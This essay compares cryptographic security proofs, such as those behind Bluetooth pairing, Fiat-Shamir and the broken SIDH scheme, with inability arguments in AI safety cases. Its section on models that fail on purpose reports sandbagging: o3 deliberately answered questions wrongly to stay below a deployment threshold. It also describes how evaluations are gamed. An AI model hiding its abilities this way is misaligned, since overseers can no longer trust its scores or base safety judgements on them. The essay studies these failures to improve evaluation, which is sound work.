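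Fischlin and Sanina found other mismatches. Lindell's analysis assumes that devices generate new public keys for every pairing, but the standard allows them to reuse keys several times. It also treats numeric comparison on its own, while real devices support several modes. In the Method Confusion Attack, by von Tschirschnitz and colleagues, the attacker pairs with one device by numeric comparison and with the other by passkey entry, in which the user types in a number. Both modes use six digits, so the user types the number from one device into the other without realising that the devices are in different modes.

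Because of such attacks, nobody can prove that Bluetooth as a whole authenticates devices. Researchers can prove something about a modified protocol, as Troncoso and Hale did for passkey entry, or prove a weaker claim about the real one. Fischlin and Sanina did the latter, showing that the keys for later connections stay secret if no attacker interferes with the first pairing and the devices turn off their older, weaker modes.

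Other protocols have had the same difficulty. Cremers and Jackson (2019), in *Prime, Order Please!*, observe that security proofs typically assume that a protocol's group (a set whose elements can be combined by a rule, like the points on a curve) has prime size, and that the software rejects anything outside the group. Many real systems meet neither condition. They added the missing details to Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on protocols or proves that none exists within its model. This let them find a new attack on Secure Scuttlebutt, a messaging protocol that had passed verification in a coarser model. They also found that some of the recommended Bluetooth fixes were less effective than hoped.

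### Random oracles

Some simplifications are deliberate. The proofs for full-domain-hash signatures use the random oracle model, which Bellare and Rogaway formulated in 1993. In this idealised model, everyone, including the attacker, must ask an oracle for the hash of an input, and the oracle returns a fresh random value for each new input. Cryptographers prove a scheme secure in this model and then replace the oracle with a real hash function such as SHA-256, whose code anyone can read.

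*The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) shows that a scheme can be secure with a random oracle but insecure once a concrete hash function replaces it. In the paper's first example, the designer plans to replace the oracle with a hash function f. The owner of a secret receives a message m, submits it to the oracle, and reveals the secret if the answer equals f(m). A random oracle almost never gives that answer, so the scheme is secure in the model. When f replaces the oracle, the answer always equals f(m), so she reveals the secret every time.

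That scheme is insecure with one particular hash function, so a designer could avoid the problem by picking the hash function at random after designing the scheme. The paper's main theorem is that some signature and encryption schemes remain insecure whichever function the designer picks. In these schemes, the owner treats a message as a program, runs it on its own text, and reveals her key if the output equals the message's hash. With a random oracle, nobody can write a program that passes this test, because it would have to predict a random value. With a real hash function, anyone can, because the function's own code passes. Running an arbitrary program could take the owner too long, so the attacker also has to supply a short proof of the program's output, which the owner can check quickly.

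Canetti and colleagues showed that a scheme with a random-oracle proof can still have a structural flaw, so an attack need not exploit a weakness in the particular hash function, as many cryptographers had believed it must. They called their schemes "unnatural" and didn't claim that any published scheme has the same fault.

Most cryptographers still use random oracles. According to *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026), they generally regard such proofs as strong evidence of security, even though the guarantee doesn't always hold in the real world. One reason is that a proof in the model rules out every attack that treats the hash function as a black box, and most practical attacks on schemes, as opposed to hash functions, are of this type. Koblitz and Menezes argued in a 2015 retrospective that there was no evidence that needing a random oracle in a proof indicates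 a real weakness. They gave examples in which designers altered a scheme to avoid random oracles and the new version had weaknesses the original lacked. The Bluetooth case also supports their view, since Lindell's proof does not use random oracles and failed to cover the real protocol for a much more mundane reason.

### Generic groups

The generic group model is a similar idealisation for schemes that rely on discrete logarithms. The attacker sees each group element only as a meaningless label, and has to ask an oracle to combine or compare two elements. Victor Shoup proved in 1997 that finding a discrete logarithm in this model takes about √p steps in a group of prime size p, or about 2¹²⁸ steps if p is near 2²⁵⁶.

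Real attackers can see more than labels. Suppose again that we want the power of 3 that leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. Since 6 = 2 × 3, and 2 is the remainder of 3² and 3 is 3¹, the answer is 3³. The fastest methods for large primes also rely on this kind of factoring, and they are so much faster than √p steps that the primes need about 3,000 bits for 128-bit security. For points on a general elliptic curve, nobody knows a comparable shortcut, and the best known attacks take roughly the number of steps in Shoup's theorem. The model therefore describes elliptic curves much better than remainders. But it also assumes that every label stands for a valid element of the group, so a proof in this model would not cover an attacker who sends points from another curve, as in the Bluetooth attack.

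### The 2025 attack on Fiat-Shamir proofs

In Schnorr's method, the checker replies to the prover's first message with a random number. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed that the prover instead hash her first message and use the result as the random number, so she can produce a complete proof on her own and publish it. If the hash function is a random oracle, she can't usefully control the result, and their method is secure for a wide class of protocols.

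Cryptographers had already found protocols for which the Fiat-Shamir step fails with any real hash function, but they had designed those protocols to fail. In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov attacked a standard protocol based on GKR, which proves that a large computation produced a certain output so that a checker doesn't have to repeat it. Blockchain companies use proofs of this type. In the interactive version, the checker tests the claimed result at a random point, where a false claim almost always fails. The Fiat-Shamir step replaces the random point with one derived from a hash of the prover's earlier messages, and the computation being checked can itself include that hash. Roughly, the attackers wrote a computation that works out the test point and agrees with the false claim there. They could do this for any hash function.

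They also showed that anyone can rewrite an existing program so that its outputs stay the same but a prover can "prove" any output he likes. So a customer who only tests what a program does can't tell whether proofs about it are trustworthy.

To use the attack, a cheater has to write or alter the program, so the attack matters most for systems that accept programs from strangers. It doesn't break a system whose operator fixes an honestly written program, and it doesn't affect Schnorr signatures, where the statement being proved is too simple to include a hash computation. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, does not expect it to lead to practical attacks and calls the circumstances "highly contrived", though less so than in earlier examples. He thinks it is important because it makes a general security proof for the method impossible. *How to prove false statements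 part 2* (2025) is harsher, calling idealised models "bogus" because they can make people confident in schemes that are completely insecure in practice.

Both views are compatible with the evidence. Nobody has reported a theft that used the attack, but the protocol was in ordinary use, so its users can no longer dismiss such failures as something that happens only in contrived schemes. One careful response is to state what a proof leaves out. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) analyses a protocol of the same family, with part of the proof checked by computer, and lists the Fiat-Shamir step as outside its scope.

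### Defining the attacker for an AI model

An inability argument also depends on a description of the attacker, and evaluators often leave parts of it unstated. The first part is the target. A claim that a model can't break into one named bank is like a claim that nobody can forge one particular message. Criminals can choose their victims, so evaluators have to show that a model would need the proxy skill even against the weakest organisation whose compromise would cause serious harm.

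The proof also specifies what help the attacker gets. In the security game for signatures, the attacker can request signatures, and the proof counts the requests. Evaluators could similarly let the model ask a human expert a fixed number of questions during the proxy task. They could then claim, for example, that the model fails even with 20 expert answers. The claim would not cover a criminal who gets better help, but readers would know its limits. The same applies to tools such as internet access, specialised software and other AI models.

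Feedback from the target also counts as help. Manger's attacker succeeds only because the server reveals which check failed. Real computer systems also return error messages, which a model can use to correct its approach. If evaluators run the proxy on a server that reports only success or failure at the end, the proxy may be harder than the threat task.

Setting the attacker's budget is harder for evaluators than for cryptographers, who can set it far above what any attacker could use. For example, machines that together performed 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about ten trillion years to perform 2¹²⁸ operations. An evaluator's budget may be smaller than a criminal's, so a safety claim should state the amount it covers and allow for falling prices. If the price of running a model fell tenfold in a year, an attacker with $10,000 could then buy what costs $100,000 today. A claim meant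 to hold for a year against that attacker would need tests at $100,000.

### Simplified test environments

A test environment plays the same role in an AI evaluation as an idealised model does in a cryptographic proof. It is always simpler than the world, and whether this matters depends on whether it gives the attacker more or less than they would really have. In cryptography, giving the attacker more is safe. For example, a signature scheme that is secure when the attacker can get any message signed is also secure when the key's owner is more cautious. Giving the attacker less is dangerous, because the proof doesn't cover attacks that use what was left out. The attacks in this section used a second error message, a free choice of y-coordinate and the code of a hash function, none of which the corresponding proofs had allowed for.

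Evaluators can apply the same test to each difference between their environment and the real one:

| Difference from the real setting | Effect on the proxy | What it does to the inability argument |
|---|---|---|
| The test network has no staff whom the model could trick | Harder | Weakens it |
| The model has no internet access | Harder | Weakens it |
| The server reports only final success or failure | Harder | Weakens it |
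| Nobody monitors the network or responds to intrusions | Easier | Safe |
| The instructions name the vulnerable program | Easier | Safe |

The differences in the first three rows can make a dangerous model fail the proxy task, while those in the last two can only make a harmless model pass it. In that case the developer may lose a useful inability argument, but no one is endangered. Evaluators can't just add up the rows, because a model that depends on tricking staff gains nothing from learning which program is vulnerable.

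Evaluators may also wrongly assume that the test is independent of the model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studies schemes that use cryptography to certify a model's accuracy or fairness without revealing the model. The company commits to one model, so it cannot swap in another later, and then proves to an auditor that this model performs well on a set of test data. The cryptography works as intended, but many of the schemes guarantee performance only on that set. A company that knows the set in advance can forge its training data so that the resulting model passes. In one experiment, such a model scored over 99% in the audit and under 30% on new data from the same source. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not detect the forgery. Six of nine published schemes were at least partly vulnerable.

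The weakness is that the company knows the questions before it trains the model, much as the cheater in the Fiat-Shamir attack knows the hash function before he writes the program. Luck and colleagues prove that a scheme is secure if the test data are independent of both the model and its training data. An auditor can meet this condition by drawing new data after the company has committed to its model.

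In an inability argument, the developer benefits when the model fails. If the developer removes everything that resembles a published set of biology questions from the training data, the model may fail those questions but still learn the same biology from other material. This can happen even if the developer does not intend to cheat. Evaluators should therefore write or choose the proxy tasks after training has finished and keep them from the developer until then.

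## Where the hardness of the reference problem comes from

A reduction shows that one problem is at least as hard as another, but not that either is hard. Rabin proved that forging his signatures is as hard as factoring. If someone found a fast factoring method, his proof would still be correct, but his signatures would be easy to forge. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but cryptographers believe that it is, because mathematicians have worked on it publicly for centuries without finding a fast method for ordinary computers.

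This record includes partial successes as well as failures. In 2020 a team factored an 829-bit product of two primes, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core. RSA keys now have at least 2,048 bits, so users can estimate how far the best attackers are from breaking them. In an inability argument, the corresponding evidence is that one model failed a test.

### Assumptions that someone could refute

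In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Naor imagines a cryptographer who presents a new signature scheme and says that it rests on the assumption that nobody can forge a signature, even after seeing many genuine ones. Her colleague wonders whether this differs at all from assuming that the scheme is secure.

Naor ranked assumptions by how easily someone could show that they are false, if they are. The designer publishes a puzzle that anyone able to break the assumption could solve, and checks the solutions people submit. The ranking depends mainly on how long the puzzle must be and how much work the checking takes.

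| Assumption | How someone could refute it | Naor's category |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring is hard | Solve a short puzzle, which anyone can check by multiplying | Efficiently falsifiable |
| Finding RSA roots is hard | Solve one of a long list of puzzles | Falsifiable |
| Nobody can forge after requesting signatures | Hand over a forging program, which the designer has to run | Somewhat falsifiable |
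| Knowledge of exponent | No known way | None |

Even for factoring, the designer has to write the puzzle carefully. Suppose that one product in a thousand is easy to factor. Then the assumption that nobody can factor even 0.05% of products is false, but a designer who publishes a single number will almost certainly pick a hard one. She would need to publish about 3,000 numbers to have a 95% chance of including an easy one. Naor shortens the puzzle by publishing a hash value and accepting any two primes of the right size whose product has that hash. Thousands of products share each value, so a solver can search among them for an easy one.

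Given numbers g and h, where h is an unknown power of g, anyone can pick a number z and raise both to the power z. The assumption in the last row is that nobody can produce such a pair without knowing z, which means that for every program that outputs pairs there is a second program that also outputs z. A critic can write a program that outputs pairs, but refuting the assumption also requires proving that no such second program exists for that program.

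The two premises of an inability argument also differ in how easily they can be refuted. To refute the claim that the model can't do the proxy task, a critic only has to get the model to do it, and the test's scoring shows whether it did. The claim that any model able to do the threat task can do the proxy is much harder to refute. A critic would need a model that can do the threat task, which may be dangerous to demonstrate, and would then have to show that no prompt, tool or training enables that model to do the proxy. Critics can therefore more easily test the premise that evaluators have already measured than the one that rests on the evaluators' judgement.

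### Assumptions made to fit one scheme

In *Cryptographic Assumptions*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) complained that cryptographers were introducing new assumptions at a growing rate, many of them hard to interpret and some hard to separate from the schemes they supported. They proposed that an assumption should be independent of the construction built on it. Otherwise, they warned, cryptographers could end up proving that a scheme is secure by assuming that it is secure.

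Koblitz and Menezes explain why such assumptions also tend to be little tested. Suppose a researcher spends a year solving an unusual problem that appears in one proof. The scheme may survive, because the proof shows only that breaking it is at least as hard as solving the problem. Its promoters can then publish a new proof based on a slightly different problem, and the researcher has wasted a year. Few people will take that risk, so the problem stays unsolved and continues to look hard.

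In 2013, Garg, Gentry and Halevi proposed a new mathematical tool called a multilinear map, and cryptographers then used it to design many ambitious protocols. Koblitz and Menezes list four versions of the underlying assumption, all of which other researchers showed to be false.

An assumption specific to one scheme can still have a good record of resisting attack. Naor points out that for AES, the most widely used cipher, nobody has a simpler assumption than "this cipher is secure". People trust AES because cryptographers have attacked it in public for more than 25 years with almost no success. Trust in an assumption therefore depends on how hard people have tried to break it, and independence from any one scheme helps mainly because more people have reasons to work on a problem that appears in many places.

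Most proxy tasks are closer to the assumptions that Goldwasser and Kalai criticised. A developer writes a task for its own safety case, tests its own model, and often keeps the details private. It has a good reason to do so, because a published task can end up in training data, whereas publishing a number doesn't make it easier to factor. But outsiders then can't build up a record of attempts. One developer's testing is also different evidence of hardness from the consensus among AI researchers that CAPTCHA designers relied on.

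### The fall of SIDH

A long public record can also mislead. In 2011, David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed Supersingular Isogeny Diffie-Hellman (SIDH), a method for two parties to agree on a secret key. It was meant to withstand quantum computers. On 5 July 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advanced SIKE, an encryption method based on SIDH, to the fourth round of its competition for new standards. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE later that month.

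SIDH uses isogenies, which are maps that take the points of one elliptic curve to the points of another and preserve addition of points. Bob starts at a public curve and follows a secret path of isogenies to a new curve, which he publishes. At the smallest proposed size, SIKEp434, the path has 137 steps with three choices at each, so his secret is in effect a 137-digit number in base 3. Alice also follows a secret path and publishes the curve where it ends.

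To reach a shared secret, Alice and Bob must each repeat their own path starting from the other's curve. To make this possible, each also publishes where their path sends two agreed points. The general isogeny problem is to find a path between two given curves. The reference problem for SIDH is easier, because the attacker also learns where the path sends those two points.

For a decade this extra information seemed of little use. An attacker who guessed Bob's first digit could not check it until he had guessed the rest. Trying every path would take about 2²¹⁷ attempts, and the best general attack, which searches from both ends, took about 2¹⁰⁸. In a talk on their work, Castryck and Decru (2023) listed two earlier attacks that went further. One worked only when the numbers of possible paths for Alice and Bob were badly unbalanced, and the other only when somebody used the same key repeatedly.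 Neither threatened SIKE, which kept the numbers of paths balanced and was designed to let people keep the same key for a long time.

Castryck and Decru (2022), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, found a way to check the digits as they go. The attack works roughly like this:

1. Guess the first digit or digits of Bob's secret and compute the curve he would have reached.
2. Build a helper curve from it, and use the two published points to glue the helper curve and Bob's final curve into a surface.
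3. Follow a chain of steps from this surface. If the guess was right, a theorem that Ernst Kani proved in 1997 guarantees that the last surface splits into two separate curves. After a wrong guess this almost never happens.
4. Keep the correct guess and repeat with the next digit.

The attacker can check guesses at the secret key digit by digit, so he needs a few hundred checks instead of 2¹⁰⁸ steps. Breaking SIKEp434 took about an hour on one processor core. The largest version took just under 21 hours, including 14 hours on the first six digits, because the method had to guess those together.

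Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a small version of SIKE, the kind of public challenge that Naor recommends. According to *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022), the new program solved it in less than five minutes. Until then, the unclaimed prize had counted as evidence that SIKE was secure. But an unsolved challenge shows only that nobody who tried had the right idea, and in this case the idea came from a theorem in pure mathematics published 25 years earlier.

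The break of SIDH came with little warning. The cryptographer Chris Peikert, quoted in StatNano (2022), said that proposed systems usually weaken gradually or fail soon after they attract attention. SIDH went from "essentially no progress for 11 to 12 years" to a total break. Two related assumptions had already failed, though. Koblitz and Menezes describe a 2014 isogeny-based signature scheme whose proof relied on a modified version of the SIDH problem. Other researchers easily solved that version in 2019. A similar thing happened in 2021 to a scheme proposed the year before. In both problems the solver had something that the original problem did not provide, so solving them didn't show that SIDH itself was weak.

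The attack on SIKE exposed no error in its security proofs. They showed that anyone who broke SIKE could solve the isogeny problem with the two published points, and this is still true. But that problem is now easy, so the proofs no longer give any reason to trust the scheme. A scheme can remain secure after its reference problem becomes easy, but SIKE did not, because the attack recovers Bob's secret. According to NIST, the SIKE team acknowledges that SIKE and SIDH are insecure and should not be used.

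The general isogeny problem, without the published points, is still unsolved. Schemes that rely on it and publish no such points, such as SQIsign, survived. Because the assumption behind each proof was explicit, cryptographers could tell within days which proofs relied on one that had failed. Evaluators who found that a kind of proxy task was misleading could identify the affected safety cases only if every safety case stated which proxies it depended on and why.

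### One model, one date, one effort

When a model fails a proxy task, evaluators learn that this version of the model failed with the prompts, tools and budget they gave it. By contrast, the claim that factoring is hard covers every possible method, and thousands of people with no stake in the answer have tried to disprove it. A small team typically runs the evaluation, with a few weeks before a release. Evaluators can limit the effect of chance by running the test many times, but 300 failures with a poor harness are weak evidence of what the model would do with a good one.

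The UK AI Security Institute's tests on a simulated corporate network show how much the effort matters. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average with a budget of 10 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) and about 16 with 100 million. Using the larger budget took more money but no more skill from the person running the test, and the institute saw no sign that the gains were levelling off. An evaluator with the smaller budget would have underestimated what an attacker willing to spend more could get from the same model.

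How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluators concerned about human criminals can try to outperform them. Developers can give the evaluators advantages that the public lacks, such as versions of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it. If the evaluators still fail, a member of the public with ordinary access would probably fail too. This comparison no longer holds if somebody steals the model's weights, the numbers that define it, because the thief can also fine-tune the model.

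The comparison with criminals doesn't help when the threat is a model acting on its own. Evaluators then have to find something close to the true limit of the model's ability, and Barnett and Thiergart think nobody currently knows how to justify a claim to have done so. The model could have access to a way of eliciting its ability that the evaluators haven't thought of.

### Models that fail on purpose

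A model may be able to hide an ability, which AI researchers call sandbagging, whereas the difficulty of factoring a number can't be faked by the number itself. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, the model o3 took a chemistry test with access to a document stating that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. In at least one run, o3 reasoned that it should keep its score below the limit and deliberately answered questions wrongly.

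The experiment presented the incentive to the model, so it doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary evaluations, but it does show that a model can recognise such an incentive and act on it. An inability argument uses the model's low score as evidence of safety, so a model that wanted to be deployed would have a motive to score low.

Detecting sandbagging is hard. In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a game in which one team trained models to hide abilities and another team couldn't reliably tell them from normal models. The second team's most successful method was to fine-tune each model on a single correct example of the task, which consistently restored the hidden ability. But the same training sometimes improved normal models too, so a rise in score didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

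This second result matters less for an inability argument than it seems, because evaluators can use the score after fine-tuning as the measurement without knowing why it rose. The remaining worry is that a model might also resist the fine-tuning, and the game's results cover only models that people had trained to sandbag.

### Who chooses the tasks

A developer that wants to release a model benefits if the model fails the proxy, and the developer usually also chooses the proxy, writes the harness and sets the budget. This can bias the result even if nobody cheats. If a dangerous model has an independent 90% chance of passing each of ten sensible-looking proxies, it has a 65% chance of failing at least one. A developer that tries all ten and builds its safety case on a failed one will therefore often have an argument, even though the model passed most of the others. The same bias arises if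 the developer keeps improving the harness after a surprisingly low score when it wants a capable product, but stops early when a low score helps its safety case.

Cryptographers have this incentive too, since the designer of a scheme also chooses its assumption, but other people can build careers on breaking that assumption. Outside evaluators could fill this role for AI models if they had the same access as the developer and published every successful attempt. The developer should also commit to the list of proxies and the pass mark before testing, and report all the results.

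### How quickly a failure expires

By April 2026, two months after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the UK AI Security Institute had tested Claude Mythos Preview on the same simulated network. The model finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. In February, a developer could have used completion of the network as a proxy task and correctly reported that its best model failed. By April, the newest model sometimes succeeded, so a developer could no longer use the proxy to rule out the threat task for that model.

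The result doesn't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no staff watching for intruders. But the developer can no longer use failure on the proxy task to argue that the model can't carry out the threat, and has to find a harder task that the threat still requires or rely on safeguards.

The partial scores gave some warning, as partial factoring records do, because they showed progress even though every model failed. With 10 million tokens each, the institute measured an average of 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Developers often plan to strengthen precautions when they see such early signs. Barnett and Thiergart object that this works only if the gap between the warning and the dangerous ability is long enough to act in, and nobody can yet predict its length.

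An old test result can also become outdated when the model stays the same. People write better harnesses, the price of running the model falls, and criminals get new tools to combine with it. Goemans and colleagues therefore include in their cyber template a procedure for updating the safety case when the threats change. They note that a developer can't withdraw an openly released model, because people have copies. Its safety case has to hold for tools that don't exist yet, and a test result from the week of release is poor evidence that it will.

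### A threshold still ruled out

Developers still make some inability claims about their strongest models. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. For known weapons of these kinds, several companies already rely on safeguards.

Developers generally support these judgements with several types of evidence. Specialists write difficult questions and research exercises for the model. In controlled trials, people plan a dangerous project with or without the model's help, and experts grade the plans for serious mistakes. Outside biologists and chemists also question the model at length and report whether it gave them ideas they wouldn't have had themselves. These tests are closer to the threat than a multiple-choice quiz, but the conclusion depends heavily on the experts' opinion.

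Naor's ranking helps to explain why novelty makes the evidence weaker. Anyone can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying, but if a model proposes a weapon that nobody has made, the evaluators have no answer key and can't safely build the weapon to test it. They may grade a workable idea as a mistake. An expert's view that the model's best ideas would fail is therefore hard to refute even if it is wrong.

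Goemans and colleagues met the same difficulty with cyberattacks. They propose proxy tasks only for conventional attacks, whose requirements people understand from experience. For new kinds of attack, they rely on monitoring after the model's release and on revising the safety case if monitoring finds a problem. This is reasonable when the first novel attack is likely to be limited and the victims can recover, but the first attack with a new pathogen that monitoring detects could already be catastrophic.

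## CAPTCHA: a reduction between two AI tasks

For one pair of AI tasks, researchers have proved that one is at least as hard as the other, and worked out how much the conversion loses. In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) studied the website puzzles of that name, which ask visitors, for example, to read a distorted word. They borrowed the cryptographers' method, with an unsolved AI problem as the reference problem, because they could not prove that no program will ever pass. They regarded the human brain as a program that does.

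### What counts as a hard AI problem

They define an AI problem as a set of instances, a probability distribution over them, and a function that gives the right answer to each. Some fraction of people must be able to answer correctly at more than a stated rate, with no time limit.

A problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program answers correctly with probability at least δ within time τ, and the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find. Hardness therefore depends on consensus, as it does for factoring. But von Ahn and colleagues noted that many AI researchers expect every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. They thought CAPTCHAs could tolerate this, because a puzzle only has to stop programs when a visitor answers it. If a new program solves the puzzles, the website can switch to others, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years. An inability argument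 is like a CAPTCHA if the developer can withdraw the model, and more like encryption if anyone can download it.

The definition of a CAPTCHA has the reduction built into it. A test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it meets two conditions:

- At least a fraction α of people pass it with probability greater than β.
- There is a (δ, τ)-hard AI problem and a program A such that, if any program B passes the test with probability greater than η, then A running B solves the problem with probability at least δ within time τ.

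In an inability argument, passing the test would be the threat task and the hard AI problem would be the proxy task. A is the harness that turns the ability to pass the test into success at the hard AI problem.

The test's code must also be public, so that an attacker lacks only the random choices made in each round. Von Ahn and colleagues give the example of a test that shows a paragraph from either a secret book or a text generator and asks whether it makes sense. The test might keep programs out for a while, but it isn't a CAPTCHA, because someone who obtained the book could pass without any advance in AI.

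### The MATCHA test and its reduction

The hard problem behind the test called MATCHA uses a public collection of n images and a public set of distortions. Someone picks an image and a distortion at random, and the solver has to say which image the distorted copy came from. A website could use this problem directly as a test, but visitors would have to search the whole collection. MATCHA asks them only to compare two images:

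1. The tester flips a coin. On heads, it shows an image beside a distorted copy of the same image. On tails, it shows an image beside a distorted copy of a different one.
2. The visitor answers "same" or "different" before a timer runs out.
3. A correct "same" passes the test, and any wrong answer fails it. After a correct "different", the tester starts another round.

A program that always answers "same" passes half the time, so a website would have to repeat the test.

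Suppose that we have a program that does well at MATCHA, and a distorted image whose original we want to find. The reduction works as follows:

1. Pair the distorted image with each of the n originals in turn, and ask the program whether the two match.
2. Collect every original for which it answers "same".
3. Pick one of these at random. If there are none, pick any image from the collection.

The program's mistakes add up over the n comparisons. Suppose it always recognises a true match but wrongly answers "same" for 5% of mismatched pairs. It passes MATCHA about 95% of the time. With 1,000 originals, though, it accepts about 50 wrong images along with the right one, so our random pick from the accepted images is correct only about 2% of the time.

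The general bound follows from the program's success rate s on the test. A program can pass only by accepting a matching pair, so it must accept matching pairs with probability at least s, and the right image is in our collected set at least that often. Half of all first rounds show a mismatched pair, so a program that wrongly accepts such pairs with probability p fails the test at least p/2 of the time. Therefore p is at most 2(1 − s), and the set contains at most 2n(1 − s) wrong images on average. Picking at random from the set then succeeds with probability at least

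s / (1 + 2n(1 − s)).

| Success on MATCHA | Guaranteed success with 10 images | Guaranteed success with 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 48% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 83% | 4.7% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 33% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 83% |

With 1,000 images, blind guessing finds the original 0.1% of the time. The reduction guarantees a better solver only if the program passes MATCHA more than about two-thirds of the time. If people pass 95% of the time, the reduction guarantees only that a program matching them gives a solver that finds the original at least 0.9% of the time. To conclude that no program can match people, a designer would have to assume that no program can find the original even 0.9% of the time, which is a much stronger assumption than that no program can find it reliably. The solver also takes 1,000 times as long as the program, so if each comparison takes a second, the image problem must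 be hard even for programs that run for about 17 minutes.

The theorem that von Ahn and colleagues derived from this bound gives an incorrect formula for η, the pass rate above which any program can be converted into a solver. For 1,000 images and a solver that succeeds a third of the time, the formula gives about 33%. But a program that always answers "same" passes 50% of the time and doesn't help find the original. The bound itself gives 99.9%. The reduction is still correct, but a designer who used the printed formula would greatly overestimate what the proof guarantees.

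### PIX, where the test is the problem

In the second family of tests, PIX, the tester shows a distorted image and asks for its label, such as the word it contains. In one version, Animal-PIX, the image shows an animal and the tester offers twenty names to choose from. The hard AI problem is the same task, to correctly label a randomly chosen and distorted image, so a program that passes the test with probability δ also solves the problem with probability δ, in the same time.

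This also means that the proof adds no evidence that programs fail PIX. To believe that they do, we have to assume that programs can't label these images under these distortions, which is the kind of circular assumption that Goldwasser and Kalai criticised in cryptography. MATCHA bases its security on a different task from the one the visitor performs, but its reduction has a large loss. Websites adopted the simpler design, PIX, and Yahoo and Hotmail were already using versions of it by 2003.

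### The first break

Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik soon wrote a program that passed Yahoo's distorted-word test about 80% of the time. In the definition's terms, they had solved the underlying labelling problem with δ = 0.8. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that no proof linked this test to reading text with other distortions, so the result did not show that the program could read distorted text in general. Mori and Malik nevertheless claimed that their algorithm was significant progress in text recognition.

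An AI problem has no key length to increase, so von Ahn and colleagues proposed repeating the test. A program that passes 10% of the time passes twice in a row only 1% of the time. Repetition works poorly once the program is nearly as good as people. Suppose people read each word correctly 95% of the time and the program 80%, with independent errors. A 50-word test with a pass mark of 45 would admit about 96% of people and 5% of the program's attempts, but few visitors would read 50 words to open an email account.

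Von Ahn and colleagues called this a "win-win situation", since either the test keeps programs out or someone has solved a useful AI problem. They supported the claim with a second construction, which uses a program that labels distorted images to let two people exchange hidden messages. The two share a secret rule that assigns a bit to each label. The sender draws a picture at random and sends it if its label stands for the bit she wants. Otherwise she draws another and sends it regardless of its bit. The receiver's program can read the labels even if a censor has distorted the pictures. With twenty equally common labels and a program that is right 80% of the time, each picture delivers the intended bit with probability 69%. Sending each bit with many pictures and taking the majority makes the message reliable.

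### Did solving CAPTCHAs bring general progress?

Designers later moved from distorted text to recognising photographs, then to puzzles that require clicking, dragging or several steps of reasoning. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight AI models on ten types of puzzle in a simulated browser. Four of the models solved every text puzzle. Results on the other types varied widely, as these four models show:

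| Puzzle type | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-5V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 100% | 100% | 83% | 42% |
| Dragging a slider into place | 98% | 69% | 12% | 76% |
| Clicking icons in order | 56% | 25% | 0% | 4% |
| Restoring scrambled tiles | 97% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all ten types | 90% | 70% | 20% | 16% |

MiniMax-M2.7 was much better than GLM-5V at reading text but much worse at sliders. So neither skill implies the other, and an evaluator who used one as a proxy for the other would misjudge one of these models. GLM-5V was far weaker than GPT-5.4 overall, yet beat it at sliders. Song and colleagues also found that success rates fell on cluttered web pages, and fell further when the test checked whether the model's clicks and drags were consistent with a genuine attempt. The scores date from the first half of 2026, so newer models may do better.

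The text results come closest to what von Ahn and colleagues had promised, because the models that solved every text puzzle are general-purpose systems that can also read text outside the puzzles. The puzzles did not necessarily cause that progress, since developers have many other reasons to build models that read.

For newer puzzles, special training can raise scores without a comparable gain in general ability. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reports that training an open 32-billion-parameter model on CAPTCHA puzzles raised its success rate from 39% to 84%. GPT-5.4 scored 57% on the same test. *CaptchaMind* (2026) describes a solver trained on 16,000 artificial puzzles of eight types, which passed 71% of real-world puzzles. The best general agents had passed only about 40% on Open CaptchaWorld, an earlier benchmark, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because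 the puzzles differ. The *CaptchaMind* solver also did well on types of puzzle it hadn't trained on, which suggests some transfer, but only to other CAPTCHAs.

Some attacks require no AI progress. One group found a flaw in the protocol that certain websites used to deliver their CAPTCHAs, wrote a bot that exploited it every time, and demonstrated the problem on YouTube and a ticket-selling site. A spammer can also pay people to solve the puzzles. The reduction covers neither case. If a program passes the test as designed, the reduction guarantees only a solution to the exact problem the designers specified, with their images and distortions. Whether this advances AI more generally depends on how broad that problem was.

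### One problem at least as hard as all the others

Researchers call a hypothetical AI problem AI-complete if it is at least as hard as every other AI problem, just as satisfiability is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Solving an AI-complete problem would always bring general progress.

In *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, Shahaf and Amir (2007) tried to make the idea precise. Ordinary complexity theory can't easily classify a task like recognising a friend's face, because nobody has a formal definition of the right answer. Shahaf and Amir therefore added a person to the standard mathematical model of a computer, and used the extended model to classify well-known AI problems. The person answers the questions that nobody knows how to program a computer to answer, and the theory counts the person's work separately from the machine's.

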